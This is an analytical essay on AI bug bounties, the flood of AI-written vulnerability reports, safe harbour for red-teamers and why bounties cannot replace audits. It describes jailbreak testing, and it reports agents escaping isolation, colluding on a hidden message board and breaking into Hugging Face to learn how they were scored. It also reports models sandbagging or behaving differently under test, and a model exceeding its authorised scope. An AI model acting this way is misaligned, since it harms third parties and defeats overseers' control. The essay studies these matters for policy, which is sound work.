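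Researchers who report AI flaws face another risk, because a model update between the report and triage can make a genuine jailbreak impossible to reproduce. The researcher then looks careless or dishonest, and under most programmes' rules she earns nothing.

Scammers could use a fake programme to collect unpublished flaws without paying for them, or to infect researchers' computers. There seems to be no well-documented example involving an AI bounty, but Google reported in January 2021 that hackers backed by North Korea had posed as security researchers, offered to collaborate with real ones and sent them files containing malware. Private jailbreak programmes could be attractive to imitate because participants expect to fill in an application form, sign a secrecy agreement and share their best method. Researchers who receive such an invitation can reduce the risk by applying through the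 company's own website.

### The flood of AI-written reports

The curl project, which maintains a data-transfer program that much other software relies on, has published the most detailed record of how AI has affected bug bounties. Stenberg reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the project's bounty programme opened in April 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In an earlier count, *curl bug-bounty stats*, 73 of 477 reports (about 15%) were valid. By early July 2025, the share of valid reports for that year had fallen to about 5%.

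In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were obvious "AI slop". Those reports can't explain the whole decline, since the valid share would still have been only about 6% without them. People submitted the other invalid reports, and Stenberg suspected some of them of using AI but couldn't prove it.

In January 2026 curl received seven AI-generated submissions in 16 hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). The project ended its bounty on 31 January and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. A few weeks later Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flow of submissions had fallen substantially. But GitHub lacked features he wanted, such as a way to publish invalid reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

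Reports then returned in greater numbers, and their quality was much better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, describes about twice the 2025 volume, with AI involved in almost every report and 15–16% of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities. By May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In the autumn Stenberg wrote that the slop had been "practically gone" since spring.

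Dropping the reward did not reduce the number of reports for long. In a message published by curl, Stenberg had suspected that removing the money wouldn't change much. It is harder to say whether ending the reward got rid of the junk, because AI tools improved over the same months. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Those projects did not all end a bounty in January, so better tools probably explain more of the improvement than curl's decision does.

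Google's experience seems to contradict this. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, citing "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". It had already complained in March about invented bugs and trivial findings, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Perhaps Google attracted more junk because it was still paying. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to, because about 85% of curl's reports in April were not vulnerabilities either. Many of those reports identified real bugs, but Google may count such reports as invalid.

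Google's freeze of its open-source bug bounty is narrower than some headlines suggest. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, describes a halt to product vulnerability reports, but Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain. It may also accept some reports on open-source code through its cloud programme. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but has not promised to reopen.

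GitHub (2026) instead divided its programme. For reports made from 27 July 2026, it lowered its public rewards and opened a permanent invitation-only track with higher pay and faster replies. Researchers qualify with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. GitHub said its queue was growing and it wanted fewer low-effort and AI-generated reports.

Other programmes have closed or stopped paying for several reasons, of which invalid AI-generated reports are only one. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments because of such reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that paid for flaws in widely used open-source software, stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026. Its HackerOne notice cited the growing number of discoveries and the limited capacity to repair them, which is a problem of too many real flaws.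 The pause also ended rewards at Node.js, which had relied on the fund's money, as the project's *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains. Intel suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, but Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* notes that Intel has not confirmed that AI was the reason.

### What it costs to check

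Suppose that it takes two hours to check a report. The time a programme spends on each valid flaw is then

(number of reports × 2 hours) ÷ number of valid flaws.

| Reports | Valid flaws | Hours of checking | Hours per valid flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 6,000 | 120 |
| 3,000 | 450 | 6,000 | 13 |

The first row uses the 5% valid share that curl saw in early 2025. In the second row, 2,000 worthless reports triple the cost of checking per valid flaw, to $12,000 if an hour of staff time costs $100. That is far more than most rewards. Two hours per report is also a low estimate. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that each report occupied three or four members of curl's security team for between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl.

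In the third row, the valid share rises to 15%, roughly what curl saw in 2026. Checking now takes about 13 hours per valid flaw, a third of the original figure. But the programme still needs 6,000 hours of checking, or more than three people working full time, and it has 450 flaws to repair instead of 50. Unlike a company, a volunteer project usually can't hire people to do this work.

This is why curl has struggled even without the slop. Its maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to get some rest. Since 26 October they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that others can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. An AI company could hardly ask people to publish jailbreaks on biological questions.

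### Why dangerous answers are harder to check

An engineer can settle most disputes about a software flaw by running the attack, but nobody can responsibly test a model's instructions involving a pathogen by following them. Someone with the right scientific training has to read them, because a language model can invent a procedure that is fluent, detailed and wrong, and the person who reports it may sincerely believe that it would work.

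If a quarter of 1,000 reports need four hours of a biologist's time on top of the usual two hours of review, the programme needs another 1,000 hours. With 50 valid flaws, the average review time per flaw rises from 40 hours to 60. The extra hours are the hardest to find, because few biologists know which details matter for a weapon, and a company won't want to show the answers to many people. A company can save some of this time by deciding in advance what it will pay for. A wrong answer from the model may still prove that the safeguard failed, so a biologist needs to see it only if the reward depends on uplift.

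A chance output can also be mistaken for a working jailbreak. Suppose a model answers a certain forbidden question 0.5% of the time, however the user words it. A script that tries 1,000 wordings once each will get five answers on average. Whoever runs the script can then report those wordings as jailbreaks in good faith, though they work no better than the ones that failed.

The company can catch lucky successes by repeating the test. Suppose it runs each reported wording 20 more times and requires at least two successes. A useless wording that works about once in 200 tries would pass only about 0.4% of the time, but a real method that works on one try in ten would pass only 61% of the time. With 200 runs the two are easy to tell apart, since the useless wording would succeed about once and the real method about 20 times. Software can do the runs, so ruling out luck is much easier than checking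 scientific accuracy.

Forgery is a simpler risk, since anyone can edit a screenshot of a chat or paste in text from elsewhere. In the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic claimed that some of the published outputs had not come from its model. A company that hosts its own model can check a reported output against its records, using a conversation identifier like the one Microsoft requests.

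### Remedies and whom they shut out

| Remedy | What it filters out | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration | Flaws that don't exist | People who notice a problem but lack the skill to reproduce it, including some victims |
| Reputation limit | Mass submissions from one account | Newcomers with several findings |
| Refundable deposit | Long-shot guesses | People with little money, or no way to pay across borders |
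| Automated checking | Duplicates and attacks that fail when repeated | People whose findings don't fit the expected form |
| Private track | Senders without a record | Newcomers, and people who won't give their name or sign a secrecy agreement |

Requiring a working demonstration is the most common remedy for false reports. GitHub asks newcomers to put effort into one before they submit, Nextcloud asks for manual checks and screenshots, and Clubic reports that OpenAI's 15% quality bonus rewards reproducible proof. But demonstrations are becoming a weaker filter. Stenberg says they used to be hard for reporters to produce and now take "a prompt or two".

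Curl's experience with an Anthropic service that scans open-source code shows what a demonstration can't establish. In November 2026 the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce it. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all, and found that the last was simply wrong and recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but 36 of those 41 overstated it. (The same service had earlier found one of curl's worst flaws in years, so the maintainers had good reason to keep reading.)

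Reputation limits work better against careless researchers than dishonest ones. HackerOne lowers a user's score for bad reports, but Stenberg points out that a new user can open another account the following week. GitHub now gives researchers without enough of a record up to four initial submissions. If each report from a newcomer of ordinary ability has a 15% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one of the four is valid is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. The limit is therefore fairly generous, but about half of such newcomers would use up their submissions without a valid report.

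A deposit addresses the cause of the flood more directly, which is that a guess costs the sender almost nothing. Curl's average reward was once $1,220, so a guess with a 1% chance of success was worth about $12 to the sender, even if it cost the project several hours. If a failed report forfeited a $50 deposit, a guess would be worth sending only if its chance of success were above

50 ÷ (1,220 + 50) ≈ 4%.

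A researcher with a solid finding would still expect to come out well ahead, but the $50 deposit would exclude those who couldn't afford it, more of them in poor countries than in rich ones. Stenberg considered a fee in 2025 and thought it rather hostile for an open project. A company that kept the deposits would also profit from rejecting reports, so it should give them to a charity or let an independent body hold them.

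Automated checking suits jailbreaks better than most flaws, because the company runs the model and can repeat an attack hundreds of times. It is much less reliable for judging severity. Stenberg finds AI poor at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, although he says the same of people. It would be sensible for software to confirm that the reported behaviour occurs and for people to decide how much it matters. Researchers would also need a way to appeal to a person, since software is most likely to misread the most original reports.

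Private programmes give researchers the most attention but also divide them the most. Under its new rates, GitHub pays an outsider $10,000 for a critical flaw and an invited researcher at least $30,000 for the same flaw. GitHub describes its public programme as a route into the private one, which makes the division easier to defend. Most AI companies that pay for biological jailbreaks lack such a route. Their open programmes generally exclude jailbreaks, so a newcomer can't earn an invitation by finding one.

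### Safe harbour for AI research

A company may close a researcher's account before her findings reach triage. In the winter of 2023–24, the artist Reid Southen was testing whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, then banned two more accounts he opened to finish the work. Companies have good reason to ban people who repeatedly try to get around their safeguards, but conscientious testers do much the same things as attackers.

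*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith testers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical one). More than 100 researchers supported the proposal in an open letter. To stop attackers from claiming the same protection, companies could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers in advance. Companies would also offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspended.

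Legal protection for researchers has advanced further. HackerOne had long offered companies a standard safe harbour for security research, and in January 2026 it published one for good-faith AI research, which covers testing for problems that aren't usually considered security flaws. It protects researchers only if a company adopts it. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law, but companies can still sue, and it is uncertain whether a study of bias or dangerous answers counts as security research.

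In October 2024 US officials also refused an exemption from copyright law for research into the trustworthiness of AI. They reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over accounts, not from the law on breaking digital locks. If that is correct, better laws on hacking and copyright would still leave Midjourney free to ban users, as it banned Southen.

Companies have granted technical safe harbours mainly to people they choose. Anthropic gives participants in its jailbreak programme a copy of its model to attack, which in effect lets them do what would normally get an account suspended. Researchers outside the programme have much less protection, because the company's disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Uuk and colleagues included vetted access with legal and technical safe harbours among the 27 measures in their survey,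 but their list of eight priorities leaves it out while including protection for whistleblowers.

A company would be reckless to promise never to ban testers, because bans are one of the few defences that make repeated attempts harder. Approving testers in advance avoids this problem but suits academics better than the hobbyists who find many jailbreaks and publish under pseudonyms. For hobbyists, a company could limit an account during a review, explain its decision and restore access if the person had reported the method promptly. Someone outside the company should hear appeals, because a safe harbour that applies only within the rules gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides whether they followed them. Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral broke its bounty rules illustrates the problem.

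## Why bounties cannot replace required assessments and audits

A company could pay every researcher fairly, catch every false report and still not know whether its new model was safe to release, because bounty researchers choose what to test. One expert in the 2024 survey said that bounties should not substitute for mandated risk assessments and expert auditing. The published summary does not include the expert's reasons, but there is a good argument for this view.

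The survey defined a pre-deployment risk assessment as a comprehensive study of a model's dangerous abilities and foreseeable misuse, with results that inform the decision to deploy. A developer can do this itself, but an audit needs an outsider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside experts with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards. Brundage also led the 2020 report that proposed bias and safety bounties. The new paper describes bounties as an ongoing form of adversarial testing, which it recommends including in audits.

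### The argument in five premises

For a risk that could kill many people, a method of assurance should:

1. cover a defined list of risks, so that nobody skips one because it is dull or hard to test;
2. reach the systems where those risks arise;
3. produce a result before the decision it informs;
4. leave the judgement to someone other than the developer; and
5. oblige someone to act on the result.

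If these premises are right, a bounty must meet all five conditions to replace a required assessment or audit. Companies' current bounties meet none of them, though current audits also do badly.

| Requirement | Bug bounty | Well-designed audit | Outside assessments today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined list of risks | The company lists what it will pay for, and researchers choose what to test | The auditor records a judgement on every item | Mostly tests of models, seldom of how the company manages risk |
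| Reach | Public products, or a copy of a model with its safeguards | Internal models, training records, security and staff | Usually the same access as an ordinary user |
| Timing | Usually after release, occasionally before | Before major decisions and after major changes | Sometimes before release, often with no later update |
| Judge | The developer | The auditor | The assessor, though the developer can influence the scope and what becomes public |
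| Duty to act | Usually none beyond the programme's own rules | Depends on the law or contract behind the audit | Rarely any |

The last three failures come from how companies run bounties rather than from bounties themselves, so a law could correct them. It could require a bounty before every release, appoint independent judges, and forbid the release until the company had repaired every serious flaw. No country seems to have tried this.

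Coverage is harder to correct because researchers choose what to test. Suppose a company lists 20 risks and 100 researchers each choose one. Ten of the risks are tedious or pay badly, so each researcher has only a 1% chance of choosing any particular one of those ten. The chance that nobody tests it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so on average between three and four of the ten go untested. Higher rewards would help, but the company could only be sure of full coverage by assigning people to the neglected risks and paying them regardless of what they found, which would amount to running a red team.

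To let outsiders examine a training run or the protection of model weights through a bounty programme, a company would have to vet them, sign contracts with them and probably bring them into its offices. They could still receive a reward for each flaw they found, but they would be doing much the same work as auditors.

Requiring a defined list also has a drawback, because an auditor who works through it may miss risks that nobody put on it. Finding such risks is a crowd's main strength. Entrants in Twitter's cropping contest found biases that the company's own researchers had not studied. The five premises therefore show that a bounty isn't enough for grave risks, but not that an audit is enough or that a company with an audit can do without a bounty.

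### Testing before release

Some surveyed experts objected that bounties come after deployment. This is true of most open programmes, but Anthropic's May 2025 round on unreleased classifiers is a partial exception.

That round tested one safeguard against one kind of attack. A decision to release a model also depends on whether its agents stay within their instructions, how well the company protects the weights, and what the model can do when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic ran the bounty, judged the results and decided how to respond, so the round met only the timing requirement, and only for one risk.

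A model can also do harm before its release. Developers use new models internally before they sell them, and may keep some for internal use only. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits must cover this use because harm can arise even if a company never offers the model to customers. A bounty before release still comes after training and often after months of internal work. An assessment has to begin earlier to inform the decision to train a model or to give it access to the company's own systems.

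### Risks an outside hunter can hardly test

The biological bounties don't measure uplift. Measuring it requires a controlled study, usually with a harmless task in place of the dangerous one. Independent researchers can rarely afford such a study, and most programmes would not pay for it.

Even a well-funded study can be inconclusive. Suppose ten of 100 people with the model complete the task, compared with five of 100 people without it. The difference is five percentage points, with a standard error of

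√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.037,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 12 points. The model might have doubled people's chance of success or made no difference. An auditor can't remove this uncertainty, but can check whether the company hid it. She can read the raw results, ask whether participants had enough time, and object if the company reports "no significant uplift" as though it meant no uplift.

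Deceptive behaviour is also hard to test for, but for a different reason. A model might behave well whenever its input looks like a test, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues expect such behaviour to become more likely as models become more capable. A bounty hunter usually sees only the final output, and so can't easily tell deception from an ordinary mistake.

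A bounty participant also sees too few outputs. If a model misleads its user in one of every 10,000 long tasks, someone who runs 500 tasks has about a 5% chance of seeing it happen. The developer's records of a million tasks would contain about 100 cases. Somebody would still have to recognise them, and a model that can tell when it is being examined might behave differently in front of an auditor too. But an auditor with access to those records, and to the model's reasoning and internal activity, could at least search for such cases.

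Outsiders can test some of a company's defences against the theft of model weights by trying to break into its systems, as Cathedral did at Anthropic. But no sensible company would invite bounty hunters to bribe its engineers or apply for jobs under false names. An auditor can assess these risks without attempting an attack, by checking how many employees can copy the weights, whether one person can do it alone, and whether anyone would notice.

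Bounty participants are least able to find failures during training and internal use. Discovering that Anthropic had left its biological classifiers off for contractors, for example, meant comparing the company's promise with the settings on every route to the model. That required no skill at jailbreaking and is routine work for an auditor with the right access.

### Two cases at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal evaluation of the agents' hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined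 the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

A bounty could have revealed part of this. Researchers looking for flaws in Hugging Face's systems might have found the ones the agents used, and Hugging Face could have repaired them. If OpenAI had used the same isolation software in a public product, someone might have found a way out of it. But no outsider could have watched 1,200 agents in an internal evaluation, and a report of one escape route would not have led anyone to expect that hundreds of agents would cooperate.

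An auditor might not have predicted it either, but before the evaluation began she could have asked who had tested the isolation, who was watching the agents' network traffic, and who could stop the run. Good answers would not have guaranteed safety, but the week's delay suggests that at least the question about monitoring was worth asking.

The other case involves GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release publicly in October 2026. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). An open bounty could not have informed that decision, because the public never had the model. A private round before release might have found examples of the model overstepping its authority, but OpenAI would still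 have needed systematic tests to learn how often it did so in ordinary work.

This case is good evidence for assessments before release, but weaker evidence for outside audits, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem and OpenAI acted on it. The public can't tell how bad the results were, or whether another company would have released the same model. A required audit would matter most when a developer gets similar results and decides to release the model anyway.

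### What experts expect from audits

The survey by Uuk and colleagues found strong support for two alternatives to bounties: third-party audits and risk assessments, both done before deployment. Depending on the risk, 62–87% of experts agreed that such audits would effectively reduce it, and 70–86% agreed that such assessments would. Almost two-thirds of respondents also included audits among the ten measures they thought would work best together.

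These ratings are opinions, not measured effects. Respondents assumed competent execution and oversight, which the law doesn't yet guarantee anywhere. Uuk and colleagues also caution that people who think a measure would reduce a risk may not want it adopted, since the survey did not account for costs. The ratings of 86% and 87% don't show which of the two measures is better, because each of the 76 respondents accounts for about 1.3 percentage points.

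Experts were less enthusiastic in their written comments. They pointed out that many risks have no standard assessment methods, and that real-world effects are hard to predict from tests before deployment. Some warned that outside evaluations could become "rubber stamps". Several thought that assessments suit concrete dangers, such as weapons and attacks on infrastructure, better than diffuse ones, such as damage to democratic processes.

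Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then corrected before release. This shows that outsiders with good access can find problems early enough for developers to fix them. It doesn't show how many serious problems the tests missed, and the tests were voluntary.

### What the law requires

Most current rules require developers to assess their own models and publish something about the results. Illinois is the first US state to require an independent audit.

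| Measure | Legal force | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Developers must evaluate the most capable models, including by adversarial testing |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the Act | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Developers describe how they use third parties |
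| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Developers describe how they use third parties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding; audits begin in January 2028 | Yearly independent audit of compliance |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary framework from January 2027 | Verification organisations assess models |
| California AB 1405 | Signed into law | State register of AI auditors |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with no legal force | An external auditor |

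Of these, only the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) clearly gives bounties a role. It lists them among the ways a company can monitor a model after release, alongside user feedback and incident forms. It covers evaluation before release separately and calls for independent evaluators to take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. Brundage and colleagues judge that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, but that the California and New York laws only partly cover the first two.

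Illinois's law is the strictest of the US measures. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act resemble the Illinois law in most other ways, but neither requires an audit.

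The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, sets requirements for audits but does not mention bounties. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of the models the Act covers, and must receive all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payments may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

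By the five premises, the Illinois audit is much better than a bounty but still incomplete. It covers a defined set of catastrophic risks, including help with CBRN weapons, serious cyberattacks without human oversight, and models that evade control. It also covers internal use. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that developers must also send the state a summary of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months. Someone other than the developer makes the audit's judgement.

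But the audit is annual, so a company that releases a model every three months could release four between audits. It also tests compliance mostly with a safety framework that the developer writes for itself. The law specifies which subjects the framework must address, but not the level of risk at which a company must stop. A developer with lax thresholds could therefore pass a properly conducted audit.

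The company's duty to act is also limited. The auditor must recommend improvements after finding material deviations, but the Senate's text does not require the company to adopt them or to delay a release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, including when a company breaks its own framework. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

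Even if the law's incident rules had been in force, they might not have covered the intrusion into Hugging Face. Most categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Whether the intrusion fell into this category would have depended on how investigators interpreted the agents' behaviour.

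California has taken a voluntary approach to outside assessment. The office of Senator McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, describes the bill as a flexible framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems and models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analysing the bill before its final amendments, called these organisations "effectively super-auditors" because they would examine whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. AB 1405 adds a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither law seems to require developers to hire an assessor or auditor, but the register and standards could make it easier to require audits later.

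The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has less legal force, because nobody can enforce it, but it involves six of the largest companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The White House commitments of 2023 had named bounties. If the companies keep to the new accord, outside auditors will become more common before any US law requires them.

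California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could mention its bounty in that description, and a reader who didn't check the bounty's scope might mistake it for an independent assessment of the whole model.

### The weaknesses of audits

Brundage and colleagues say that auditing as they define it does not yet exist for the most capable AI systems. They reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators could only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. A few government institutes had seen more, including models' reasoning and internal documents. Someone with an ordinary user's access can't examine how a company trains a model or uses it internally, even if her report is called an audit.

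Illinois will require broader access but lets companies restrict how auditors use it. To protect secrets, a developer may ban note-taking and copying or require auditors to read documents on its premises. These rules are reasonable for information about weapons or the protection of model weights, but they make it hard for auditors to analyse a large set of records themselves or show a difficult case to a colleague.

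Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels so that readers know how much an audit establishes. The lowest matches current best practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest are not yet feasible. Only at the top level could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important, so every audit in the near future will depend partly on the developer's honesty.

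The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest level. Several METR employees co-wrote the paper, so this is partly a judgement on their own organisation's work. More generally, people who assess AI companies for a living stand to gain from more auditing, just as bounty platforms stand to gain from more bounties.

Auditors also depend on their clients for income. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The problem could be worse in AI, because so few companies develop the most capable models. Illinois's ban on payment by results removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but auditors who want to keep the work still have a reason to be lenient, because the developer chooses them and can replace them the next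 year. Brundage and colleagues recommend rules against shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways to pay for audits.

The lack of standards was the main industry objection to the Illinois bill. A representative of TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the state would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

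TechNet's concern is legitimate, although it has an obvious interest in lighter rules. Latham & Watkins also expect a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because accountants may not know enough about AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The delay until 2028 gives auditors time to develop methods, but it may also encourage them to focus on what is easy to verify, such as whether a document exists and is properly signed, instead of whether the safeguard it describes works.

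An audit can also become outdated quickly. Suppose an auditor checks a company's settings once a year and a safeguard fails at a random time. The check has about a 92% chance of falling during the failure if it lasts 11 months, but only about 8% if it lasts one month and 2% if it lasts a week. The auditor could also find past failures if the company kept good records and she thought to look at them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want periodic reviews combined with automated monitoring, plus extra reviews after a serious incident or a major change. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true.

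### Using a bounty as evidence for an audit

A bounty works well for covering some of the time between audits, since researchers test the product all year and notice changes the company may not have announced. An auditor could treat a confirmed universal jailbreak as a sign that her earlier conclusion about the safeguard no longer held. The company would then have to repair the safeguard and have it retested before relying on that conclusion again.

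Even when no single report is alarming, a bounty's records show how long repairs take, which flaws come back after an update, and whether the developer judges reports fairly. Suppose a developer rejected 300 reports in a year, 10% of them wrongly. An auditor who re-examined a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one mistake. This would be an inexpensive check on a developer that is otherwise the only judge of reports, and it would give researchers some protection without requiring them to appeal.

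The auditor would need the full reports, including those the company had dismissed. Non-disclosure agreements should therefore let participants talk to her. She would also need to compare records between companies, which is difficult at present. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, one collects 53 pieces of information and another only seven. A standard format such as FLARE-AI's would help auditors as much as it helps the people who sort reports.

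Audits could also shape bounties. If an auditor found that nobody had tested a particular product or kind of misuse, she could ask the company to add it to the bounty's scope or raise the reward for it. The company would then have a better basis for choosing the scope than convenience or publicity, and participants would spend some of their time on the areas where the auditor was least sure.

The danger is that people read a bounty's silence as evidence about risks it never tested. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious weakness in its internal use of models. If the bounty can't reach internal systems, it will produce no report about the weakness whether or not it exists, so the chance remains 50% after a year without reports. Now suppose that an auditor would find such a weakness 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance falls to

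(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29,

or 29%. The audit has provided real information, but nobody should describe the company as safe on the strength of it. An audit limited to an ordinary user's access would leave the figure at 50%, just as the bounty did.

Managers, like the public, may believe that a large unclaimed reward has settled the question of biological misuse. If they do, they may spend less on studies of uplift or on checking which users bypass the classifiers. A company can reduce this risk by publishing the bounty's scope next to every claim about it and naming the main dangers that participants could not test.

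Misleading claims may soon carry a legal risk in Illinois too. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that a ban on material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk takes effect in January 2027, a year before the first audits. The Senate's text exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that presented a narrow jailbreak bounty as proof that its models posed no catastrophic risk would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable.
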